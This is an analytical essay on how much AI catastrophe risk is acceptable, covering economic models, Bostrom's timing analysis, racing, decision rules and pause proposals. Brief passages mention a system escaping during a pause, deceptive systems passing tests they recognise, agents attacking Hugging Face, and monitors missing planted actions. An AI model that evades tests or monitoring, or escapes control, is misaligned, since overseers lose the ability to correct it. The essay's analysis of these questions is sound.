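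The case for a smaller programme doesn't depend on the model. Spending $100 billion costs each American about $300. At a value of $10 million per life, the programme pays for itself if it lowers the chance of extinction by 0.003 percentage points, or about 1 in 33,000. Research that removed even a small part of a 1% risk would meet this threshold. The model's formula gives a more pessimistic result because, under it, the first billions achieve little more than later ones. But a young field may still have cheap, useful measures that nobody has tried.

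### When nobody knows how well safety research works

Jones's figures for the effectiveness of spending are guesses, and nobody has measured how much a year of safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks what a regulator can promise without knowing that effect. The regulator wants to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling and to delay each stage of development by no more than a year, so that a rival cannot catch up.

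Gan proposes that the leading developers learn first and develop later, putting all their computing power into safety research for a year. Computing power quadruples in that time, so they can then carry out their original development plan with an eighth of their computing power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. In Gan's example, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Customers receive nothing for the first two and a half years and lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

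Both promises hold only if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. Below 57%, they could not hold under any plan. The assumed productivity and the 75% come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, so the 8% is an illustration rather than a forecast. Gan reports the lost services and the risk separately, without putting a price on either. A government could use the result to decide how much evidence of progress to require before development resumes.

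### Rivals instead of a single decision-maker

Both of Jones's models assume that one decision-maker acts for everyone. In reality, several companies and governments choose separately, and each bears only part of the cost of a disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows the difference with two competitors. A planner who cares about both should deploy AGI only if its value exceeds

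[I + 2 × (1 − π) × D] ÷ π,

where I is the investment, π the chance that deployment is safe, and D the loss that ruin would cause each competitor. Suppose I is 10, D is 100 and π is 90%. The planner needs a value of at least 33, while a company that counted only its own ruin would replace the 2 with a 1 and need only 22. Billions of people would share the ruin in reality, so the gap between a company's threshold and humanity's would be far larger.

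*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that above a certain market size, competition leads firms to race towards AGI even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them. Jones, quoted by Gilson, explains that a laboratory may think it "should be part of the race" because it believes that the others will continue whatever it does and that it might be safer than they are.

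Rivals do not always race, however. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety measures improve at a fixed rate. A disaster would end both firms' profits. If the danger is low, racing is the only stable outcome of the kind Fudenberg and Koh mainly study. If the danger is high, mutual restraint is stable and the model's racing strategy is not. In between, either can happen, so the firms' expectations of each other matter. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest systems, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. The model is encouraging only if firms would recognise a high danger, and the wide spread of expert estimates is a reason to doubt that they would.

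Jones's cutoffs are therefore a standard for judging what companies do, not a prediction of it. Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research. Developers in countries without such a tax could keep racing.

### Pricing the death of everyone

Economists derive the value of a statistical life from small risks to individuals. A value of $10 million means that people will pay about $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. At the same rate, they would pay $1 million to avoid a 10% chance, which is more than most people could afford. Simple multiplication can therefore overstate what people would pay to avoid large risks. Jones's spending model partly allows for this, because giving up consumption hurts more the less people have left.

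The figure could also be far too low. When one person dies, their children, friends and unfinished work usually survive, but extinction would destroy these too. Jones admits that *The A.I. Dilemma* treats the certain death of 10% of the population as equal to a 10% chance that everyone dies, since each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people think extinction is much worse, and giving it more weight would lower the acceptable risk.

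*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) raises a different objection, that such research takes for granted that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. The objection affects the size of the risk but not the method. An analyst who thinks half of all takeovers would spare humanity can halve the probability of extinction and repeat the calculation.

Using the average American's value of life also hides how much the acceptable risk varies with consumption. With γ = 2, a person who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 times their own annual consumption (7 × 0.5 − 1), and should accept a 2% yearly risk in return for 10% growth. A person who consumes twice the average values it at 13 times, and should refuse even a 1% risk. By this reasoning, the wealthy people who run AI companies ought to be among the most cautious. Jones wonders in the slides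 whether entrepreneurs are less averse to risk than other people.

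## Weighing longer lives against the risk and choosing when to build

In Jones's model, a cautious society would accept far more risk of extinction for longer lives than for greater wealth. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes longer life the main benefit and compares years of life gained with years lost, which avoids putting a price on a life. It adds the option of waiting until superintelligence is safer.

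Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, an analogy he prefers to the Russian roulette comparison some writers have made. A patient with severe heart disease may have only months to live, with a small chance of dying each day. An operation could kill the patient at once, but if it works, it brings many more years in better health. The patient could wait for a more skilful surgeon but might die in the meantime. Everyone now alive is in a similar position, because without some great change in medicine they will all die, most within decades.

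The comparison depends on a moral assumption about whose welfare counts. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is good or bad because of its effects on particular people, here those alive now. On an impersonal view, the welfare of possible future people also counts. Bostrom uses the first view throughout the paper and leaves the second for later work.

### The go or no-go rule

Suppose society must either launch superintelligence now or never build it. Let p be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, L₀ the average number of years people have left without superintelligence, and L₁ the number they would have if it went well. Launching raises life expectancy if

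(1 − p) × L₁ > L₀, or p < 1 − L₀ ÷ L₁.

Bostrom sets L₀ at 40 years and L₁ at 1,400, so the break-even risk is 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400, or about 97%.

The 40 years is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth, 73, minus the median age, which is a little over 30. The 1,400 years comes from the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. Someone who kept that rate forever would live another 1 ÷ 0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400.

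The first input is a fair approximation. The second is much more speculative, because it assumes superintelligence would end ageing for everyone almost immediately. Bostrom calls the second input conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent many accidents and infections. But if superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40 ÷ 60, or 33%.

The break-even risk remains high even if the 1,400-year figure is unlikely to be right. Suppose superintelligence has a 10% chance of abolishing ageing and a 90% chance of adding 20 years. The average is then 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 60, or 194 years, and the break-even risk is still 79%. Most of that average comes from the small chance of an enormous lifespan, which is a good reason to ask whether people should make this decision by averaging years.

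Under these assumptions, 97% is the level of risk below which launching would raise life expectancy, and Bostrom has warned against reading it as an acceptable risk. The rule leaves out fairness and gives the same weight to a person's thousandth year as to their fortieth. His paper adds that the models do not on their own support any particular policy.

The rule also gives strange results if a misaligned superintelligence might spare people. Bostrom notes that the tolerable chance of misalignment could then be higher than 97%, plausibly as high as 100%. Greenblatt guesses that half of humanity would survive a takeover. In that case, launching would pass the test even if a takeover were certain, provided the survivors lived for more than 80 years on average. This gives us little reason to welcome a takeover, because this version of the rule counts years of life but ignores their quality.

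### How long to wait for safety

In the next version, safety research reduces the risk by a fixed share each year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. Bostrom gives everyone a constant yearly death rate of m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. If the risk shrinks at a continuous rate r, life expectancy is highest when society launches at the moment the risk has fallen to

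p = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r).

If safety progress cuts the risk by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the threshold is 0.0243 ÷ 0.1304, or 18.6%. A starting risk of 20% falls to that level in 8 months, and a starting risk of 50% in 9.4 years.

As safety progress gets faster, the best waiting time first rises and then falls. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, launching at once is best because waiting reduces it too little. At 10% a year the best wait is 9.4 years, but at 50% a year it is 3.9 years because researchers finish most of the safety work sooner. With no progress, launching at once is best for any risk below 97%, and never launching is best above that.

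These short waits depend on a questionable death rate. A rate of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people die each year, but Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.8% of the world's population a year. The constant rate gives the right average lifespan but puts too many deaths in the first few years, which makes a short delay look more harmful than it is. With the actual death rate, the threshold in the example falls from 18.6% to about 6%, and the best wait for a starting risk of 20% rises from 8 months to about ten years. The go or no-go rule doesn't change, because it uses only the average lifespan.

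### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds three refinements cumulatively. The table shows the best waits he reports for safety progress of 10% a year. The break-even risks follow from his formulas and apply to a choice between launching now and never launching.

| Version of the model | Break-even risk | Best wait if risk starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
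| Years of life only | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years discounted by 3% a year | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life also twice as good after launch | 72% | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years also worth less and less | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting makes the largest difference to the break-even risk. If each year of life counts for 3% less than the year before, years centuries away count for almost nothing. A life expectancy of 1,400 years is then worth about 33 years today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. This lowers the break-even risk from 97% to 44% (1 − 18.2 ÷ 32.6). The 97% figure applies only if a year of life in the thirtieth century counts as much as next year.

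A better life after launch makes the best launch date earlier, but only up to a point. Once that life is very attractive, the main concern is surviving to live it, and people could die either in a failed launch or from other causes while they wait. With these settings, even an infinitely good life would justify an immediate launch only if the risk of failure was below 34%.

The last row allows for caution. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss in which heads doubles their remaining life and tails kills them immediately, so he raises discounted years of life to the power of 0.74, a typical value from health economics. That exponent still describes a fairly bold person, who would take the same gamble with a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of immediate death. For someone who insisted on a 90% chance of winning, the break-even risk in the last row would be about 18% rather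 than 61%. Nobody knows whether an exponent estimated from ordinary lives also describes how people would value lives of many centuries.

Even in this most cautious version, if the chance that everyone dies starts at 50% or more, society's best launch date is when that chance has fallen only to about 21%.

### Priority for the worst off

Many people think a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is badly off, a position philosophers call prioritarianism. Bostrom gives no table for this refinement, but argues that it makes the best launch date earlier. The old and the sick may not live to see a later launch, and people with miserable lives have less to lose. People in poor countries are on average younger than people in rich countries, but still have fewer years left to live.

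Some people, however, believe that a life is more or less complete at about 70 and that further years add little. On that view the young are the worst off, because they have not yet had their share, and the best date moves significantly later. Bostrom rejects this view because old age is unattractive now largely due to illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

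Under the threshold formula, the best launch date for a person depends heavily on their current death rate, so no single date is best for all existing people. With safety progress of 10% a year, a person who has a 10% chance of dying this year should want to launch as soon as the risk of catastrophe is below 48%. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that superintelligence would provide, so m₀ equals m₁ and the threshold is zero. If only years of life count, that person should prefer to wait for as long as they stay young and the risk keeps falling. Averaging the interests of existing people hides this serious conflict between them.

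### Reaching capability quickly, then pausing

Safety research has progressed at a steady rate so far. Bostrom expects it to progress fastest just after a sufficiently capable system exists, because researchers can then examine the system itself and use it to help them. He expects them to solve the easiest problems within a year or so.

In one of his eight scenarios, the system is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at an annual rate of 70% for 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. If the risk starts at 50%, it is about 39% when the system arrives, 27% after 0.3 years and 20% after 1.3 years. It is best to pause for those 1.3 years and then launch, because progress slows sharply afterward. The best pause is 9 months if the risk starts at 20%, and 2.2 years if it starts at 80%.

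If society could also hurry the first phase, the best plan for a starting risk of 50% would be to build the system immediately and still pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In this scenario, hurrying gives people the benefits five years sooner, but it also means losing five years of earlier safety research, and the risk at launch that everyone dies is 26% instead of 20%. At a starting risk of 80%, hurrying no longer helps.

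The conclusion depends on a burst of safety progress that removes nearly half of the remaining risk in 1.3 years, and nobody has measured such a burst. It is plausible, since OpenAI's staff discovered failures in a long-running model that earlier tests had missed. But a system powerful enough to study could also do harm during the pause, and Bostrom's model allows an AI catastrophe only at launch. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any launch. If a capable system could escape during the pause, pausing would be more dangerous than the tables suggest, and so would rushing to the point where a pause is necessary.

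Bostrom also considers tests that reveal how dangerous a system is, so that society can follow a rule for when to launch based on the results instead of choosing a date in advance. In the scenario above, when the starting risk is unknown, tests extend the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another scenario, they shorten the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years because good results make it reasonable to launch sooner. These tests do not account for a deceptive system that behaves well when it recognises a test.

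### Medical progress without superintelligence

The harm from waiting depends on how many people would die in the meantime, so better medicine would justify a longer wait. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years. Society could then wait 50 years for safer superintelligence, with fewer deaths over that time than in ten years at today's rates.

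He also calculates what happens in the five-year scenario if the death rate falls to 1/1,400 as soon as a capable system exists but before anyone launches it.

| Starting risk | Best pause at today's death rate | Best pause if the death rate plummets |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9 months | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 80% | 2.2 years | 7.4 years |

With a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%, the last figure rises to 22 years.

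DaystarEld, who commented on the paper online, objects that Bostrom never estimates the chance of major life extension without superintelligence. Bostrom models safety research in great detail, but his main tables treat this chance as close to zero. The objection is strong because narrower AI has already helped to find a drug that has reached a Phase 3 trial, and a 30-year-old has several decades to benefit from further advances.

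Bostrom accepts that progress in longevity medicine would make a longer delay best for existing people, but notes that progress has been slow. He thinks AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, and sees this as another reason to pause late rather than early. That reply is reasonable, but it still doesn't provide the missing probability. A large fall in the death rate also seems unlikely within the year or two that most of his pauses last, because new treatments need trials and must then reach billions of people. The objection therefore matters most to the decision about whether to slow development now.

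### What people want and whether they consent

Häggström finds it reckless that Bostrom considers only people alive today in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He calls the paper's statement of this limit "a kind of deniability clause", since Bostrom can answer critics of his conclusions by saying he was only working out what one moral view implies. In the online discussion of the paper, another critic observes that the paper often leaves this limit out, as when it calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this holds only on a person-affecting view.

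Bostrom replies that he does not consider the person-affecting view correct by itself. He treats it as one member of a "moral parliament", in which a person who is unsure about ethics gives several theories a share of the votes. Working out what each theory recommends is a sensible first step that philosophers often take. But readers can easily mistake one theory's recommendation for the overall conclusion, especially when the other theories' recommendations are missing.

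Häggström also argues that the calculation misrepresents the preferences of the people it is meant to benefit. He expects that most ordinary people would refuse a 1,000-year life if it came with even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030. This is a guess that a survey could test. People also care about their children, their culture and whether the world continues. Bostrom considers concern for relatives but thinks its effects roughly cancel out, because old people want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and young people want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. Nothing similar offsets concern for people not yet born.

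People disagree about how much the public cares about future generations. Those who think it cares little cite falling birth rates and research by Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked in the plainest way did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Bostrom adds that governments spend much more on current citizens than on the distant future. Critics answer that governments plan for nuclear waste centuries ahead, and that almost any politician would regard universal infertility as a catastrophe even if everyone alive lived out a happy life. Both sides have a point, since people can care about future generations but care less about them than about people alive today. But Bostrom's tables give future generations no weight, a position very few people hold.

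The surgery comparison is weakest on consent. A surgeon needs the patient's permission, but superintelligence would be built by a few companies and affect eight billion people who want different things. Häggström, who wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent first, thinks the paper's silence on the matter suggests "a shockingly elitist mindset". Bostrom replies that a patient who makes the final decision still benefits from an analysis of the odds, and that the analysis does not depend on who ought to decide. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it does not give any developer the right to act on the result, and Bostrom does not claim that it does.

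Another objection concerns a footnote in which Bostrom lets p stand for the expected share of people who die. Under the go or no-go rule, a 97% chance that everyone dies is then equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous, even though it leaves survivors who could have descendants. Bostrom answers that deliberately killing people in a lottery may be worse than allowing a technology to develop, even if the expected number of deaths is the same, and that the lottery would produce extremely unequal outcomes. He may well be right, but a calculation that counts only years of life includes neither reason.

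### The impersonal view

Bostrom took a very different view in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), arguing that safety matters far more than speed. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, it would lose almost nothing from a delay of a few decades compared with what it would lose from extinction. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of 10 million years, which is 1% of that future.

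Estimates of how many future lives are at stake can be just as extreme. Häggström quotes an estimate from a 2013 paper by Bostrom that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. A millionth of a percentage point is one in 100 million, so the estimate implies at least 10¹⁶ future lives. Häggström wrote in 2016 that the thought of politicians taking this claim literally made him "extremely uneasy", so he is not simply replacing one calculation with another. Anyone who doubts that lives of 1,400 years should dominate a decision has at least as much reason to doubt that 10¹⁶ hypothetical people should.

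In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord argues that an existential catastrophe would be uniquely bad because it would destroy humanity's whole future. He gives reasons besides the number of future people, suggesting, for example, that we owe it to past generations not to let everything they built come to nothing. Ord wants humanity to reduce existential risk to a low level first and then take its time over irreversible choices. Someone who accepts his argument could support a long delay without believing any particular estimate of how many people might live.

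The threshold formula can show how far apart the two moral views are. Replace each person's chance of dying with b, the yearly chance that something other than AI ends humanity's future. If superintelligence would remove that danger and the future is very long, the best time to launch is when

p = b ÷ (b + r).

Suppose b is 0.05% a year, or about 5% a century, which is somewhat more than Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics alone. With safety progress of 10% a year, society should wait until the risk is about 0.5%. Getting there from 20% takes 36 years, compared with 8 months in Bostrom's simplest timing model. So someone who accepted all of Bostrom's factual assumptions could still want a delay more than 50 times as long.

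The impersonal view allows some risk. If safety progress were only 1% a year, the threshold would rise to about 5%, since other dangers would accumulate during a very long wait. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder also warns that selfish actors would accept more risk, so sharing safety techniques with them may not always reduce existential risk. For example, a developer who considers a 20% risk too dangerous might go ahead if those techniques cut it to 10%, even though humanity would do better to wait.

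Delay also carries risks on either view. Bostrom worries that a pause might push research into less careful countries or turn into a permanent ban. If superintelligence is necessary for most of what humanity could become, a permanent ban would be an enormous loss.

A person can take a position between these extremes. One reader modified Bostrom's simplest timing model to suppose that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, that sacrifice would allow a wait of nearly 11 years instead of 8 months and lower the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%.

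## Choosing a policy when the probabilities are disputed

Governments and developers have to choose a policy before forecasters agree on the danger, because carrying on as before is also a policy. They can still choose which decision rule to use. Some rules require a good estimate of the probability of catastrophe and others hardly use it, so different rules can lead to opposite policies from the same facts.

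### Expected value and the 5.5% line

Suppose that proceeding with superintelligence yields 100 units of benefit if there is no catastrophe and −1,000 if there is one. Delay yields 40 either way. If p is the chance of catastrophe, proceeding is worth

(1 − p) × 100 − p × 1,000 = 100 − 1,100p.

At a 5% risk this comes to 45, so a government that maximises expected value should proceed. It should delay if the risk is above 60 ÷ 1,100, or about 5.5%.

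The rule makes every trade-off explicit, so critics can see exactly which number they reject. But two advisers who put the risk at 5% and 6% will give opposite advice, and a change in a survey's wording can move experts' answers by more than one percentage point. A wrong choice loses little, however, when the true risk is near the threshold. If the true risk is 6%, proceeding is worth 34, only 6 less than delay, but at 20% it is worth −120, which is 160 less than delay.

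### What better evidence is worth

With perfect information, the government would know in advance whether its project would end in catastrophe. It would proceed in the 95% of cases that would go well and delay in the rest, for an average of 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 40 = 97. Without the information it gets 45, so the information is worth 52. Barrett and Baum treat this figure as an upper limit on what to spend on reducing uncertainty, because no study can provide more than perfect information.

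Real research only narrows the estimate. Suppose the 5% is an average of two equally likely possibilities, 1% and 9%, and a research programme could find out which is true. The government would proceed at 1%, for an expected value of 89, and delay at 9%, for 40. The average is 64.5, so the programme is worth 19.5. If the possibilities were 4% and 6%, it would be worth only 3. If they were 1% and 5%, it would be worth nothing, since the government would proceed in both cases. Research has value only when it could change the decision, which is a reason to study the questions that divide people who would proceed from those who would delay.

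A test of the finished system can be worth more than a better forecast. Imagine one that catches 80% of catastrophic systems and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones, with the government delaying after any failure. The expected value is

0.855 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.135 × 40 = 80.9,

so the test is worth about 36 of the possible 52. If dangerous systems recognise the test and it catches only 20% of them, its worth drops to about 5.

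### When a tiny probability decides everything

The 5.5% line depends on the size of the loss. If the loss is −1,000,000 instead of −1,000, the line falls to 0.006%. Barrett and Baum found published values for preventing human extinction that range from $600 trillion to infinity. If the loss is infinite, even a one-in-a-trillion risk rules out the project. They add that solving society's problems could be worth at least as much. If both the loss and the benefit are infinite, the calculation gives no answer.

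Philosophers call this difficulty Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. However little you believe the promise, the stranger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

One response is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off, say one in a million. But a developer could then divide a risky programme into a thousand steps, each just under the cut-off, and ignore them all. Another response is to set a ceiling on the badness assigned to any outcome. This limits how much an unlikely catastrophe can affect the calculation, but someone has to choose the ceiling, and it implies that beyond that point more deaths make no difference.

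How far the case for delay relies on this sort of reasoning depends on the probability of catastrophe. If the risk of proceeding is 0.38%, the superforecasters' median, delay has the higher expected value when a catastrophe is more than about 157 times as bad as success is good, which many people would accept of extinction. With Thorstad's 0.00002%, a catastrophe would have to be 3 million times as bad. The objection is therefore strong against anyone who accepts a figure like Thorstad's and still demands a delay on grounds of expected value, but it has little force against people who put the risk at several per cent, because a risk of that size isn't tiny.

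### Fixing the safety goal first

Cost-effectiveness analysis avoids putting a monetary value on extinction. The analyst takes a safety goal as given and looks for the cheapest way to reach it. Barrett and Baum use this method to compare giving up superintelligence with funding safety research. Giving up superintelligence might greatly reduce the risk, but it would be expensive to enforce and would sacrifice the benefits. Research costs much less and could be more cost-effective, although it fails if the safety measures take longer to develop than superintelligence does.

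Someone still has to set the goal, and that choice can determine the policy. Another option in the example could be extra safety work, which gives up 10 units of benefit and cuts the risk by two-fifths, from 5% to 3%. Safety work would then meet a goal of 3% with the least lost benefit, but only delay would meet a goal of 1%, and it gives up 60 units.

A maximum tolerable risk is a legally binding goal of this kind, and other industries have them. Under the US nuclear regulator's safety goals, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a plant's neighbours' existing risk of accidental death, or about 1 in 2 million a year. In aviation, any single failure that would destroy an airliner should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, so a plane that flies 60,000 hours in its lifetime would have at most about a 1 in 17,000 chance of each such failure.

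Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% in a decade averages at least 1% a year for every person on Earth, roughly 20,000 times the nuclear goal. Amodei's 10–25% has no end date and also covers disasters that many people might survive. If it meant extinction within a century, it would still be at least 2,000 times that goal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI's governance researchers, calls even a 10% chance of extinction wholly inconsistent with how societies manage other risks.

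This rule is attractive because a regulator can apply it without settling most of the dispute about probabilities. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100 is about 1 in 20,000 a year, still some 100 times the nuclear goal. A regulator who applied that goal to AI would refuse permission whether the superforecasters or Hubinger were right.

The comparison is imperfect because engineers calculate a reactor's figure from tested parts and operating records, while the AI figures are personal judgements. A developer therefore could not be checked against such a limit in the way a power company can. A fixed limit also ignores benefits. Critics of nuclear regulation argue that strict limits cause deaths by keeping coal plants open, and a limit on AI could do the same if superintelligence would have cured diseases. But I find it hard to see how that argument could justify a factor of 20,000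 without the consent of the people exposed.

### Precaution and options that survive a mistake

Under the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, the best-known statement of the precautionary principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection against damage that could be serious or irreversible. Few people would object to this version, but a stricter one puts the burden of proof on the developer. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports it.

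Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, and argues that the driver should stop because slowing to 50 wouldn't remove the danger. The analogy captures the best argument for precaution, which is that stopping is reversible, unlike going over the edge. But it omits the risks of delay, such as a more reckless rival finishing first or a pandemic that AI could have prevented. A rule against every option with a disastrous worst case would therefore forbid all of them, including delay.

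A more flexible approach is to choose an option that does tolerably well under many different assumptions. The table gives the expected value of three options at four levels of risk.

| Option | 1% risk | 5% risk | 10% risk | 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 89 | 45 | −10 | −120 |
| Proceed with extra safety work | 83 | 57 | 24 | −42 |
| Delay | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

An option's regret is the amount by which it falls short of the best option in the same column. If the true risk could be anything from 1% to 10%, safety work has a largest regret of 16, compared with 49 for delay and 50 for simply proceeding. A committee that can't agree on a probability could still agree on safety work. But if one member insists on including 20%, the largest regret for safety work rises to 82 and delay becomes the better choice, so the committee still has to agree on which probabilities to consider.

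### Continuing with more safety work

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and hold back their models, and is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He thinks good choices can make the risk very small. He considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. He is right that the risk is not fixed, which is why the table gives safety work its own row. Jones's case for spending $100 billion a year also assumes that the risk can be changed.

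Safety work needs time as well as money. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. In November Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days and attributes the difference to commercial pressure.

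Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to what Amodei says the work requires. Anthropic describes its promise as an experiment and may lengthen the wait. It has also put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. These delays are a real sacrifice for a company that had just gone public, but by Amodei's estimate they provide only a fraction of the time needed.

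In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks why the industry should regulate itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Amodei does want legislation, including audits and limits on self-improvement, so he and Karpf disagree more about how much trust the companies deserve until it passes than about the need for rules.

### Limits on capability

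Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued on 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and that a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. This is close to setting a maximum tolerable risk, except that the limit applies to measured capability instead of the disputed probability. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 30% might still agree on whether anyone can monitor a given model.

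The suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. A model that gives each correct next word a 1 in 8 chance has a perplexity of 8. Lower perplexity is better, and "loss" is the logarithm of perplexity.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own figures four days later and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to relying on loss. Loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's example: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149 on a general measure of capability. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. It would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where Kaplan thinks the danger of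 misalignment may be greater. He wants developers to also track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, among models anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as at the frontier, with a range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov doubts we can assume the same holds for the leading companies' models, but if it does, a cap on perplexity would at best halve the speed of progress.

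Companies could also cheat. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Companies would also keep discovering better training methods without using them, and AI could then advance very quickly if the limit were lifted or a rival stole the methods. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, preferably with limits on research into those methods, because even a temporary slowdown gives more time and a crude standard can be improved.

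That seems a fair judgement of the measure. The larger gap is enforcement. Altman and Brockman named no initial limit, inspector or penalty, so companies currently have no specific rule to break.

### A pause with conditions

A conditional pause lets development continue until an agreed warning sign appears. Developers might stop, for example, if their monitors miss more than 1% of the dangerous actions that testers plant, and resume when the monitors improve. OpenAI has called for shared standards on "when development should slow or stop". Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

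The value of such a policy depends on what share of catastrophic systems the test described earlier catches. If the test catches 80% of them, stopping after a failed test is worth 91, 81, 68 and 42 at the four levels of risk in the table, more than any other option at each level. If it catches 20%, stopping after a failed test is worth 85, 50, 5 and −83, and delay is better once the risk passes about 6%. Like Bostrom's figures, both sets assume that the system does no harm before launch.

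Companies also have reasons to overlook the warning sign. Anthropic says it will extend its current delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, but Anthropic itself will judge that progress. To address this, Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators such as METR the same access as employees, as some bank supervisors have. These evaluators could check whether a company keeps its promises, but they can't require its rivals to make any.

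For that reason the staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for government help. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers. He said they wanted to be able to pause later, with a third party to confirm that everyone had stopped, but did not want a pause now.

### An international agreement

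Competition changes the example because delay yields 40 only if everybody delays. Suppose that if one country waits, a rival builds superintelligence at the same risk, and the waiting country gets 60 units instead of 100 if the project goes well. At a 10% risk, proceeding is worth −10 and letting the rival proceed is worth −46. Both governments may therefore proceed even though they expect a loss and would each get 40 if both waited. Two hurried projects are probably more dangerous than one, so proceeding is probably worth less than −10.

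MIRI's researchers estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, with nobody enforcing it elsewhere, might last a couple of years. Under their draft treaty, the two countries would lead a coalition that polices the rest of the world. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Training DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones on that scale.

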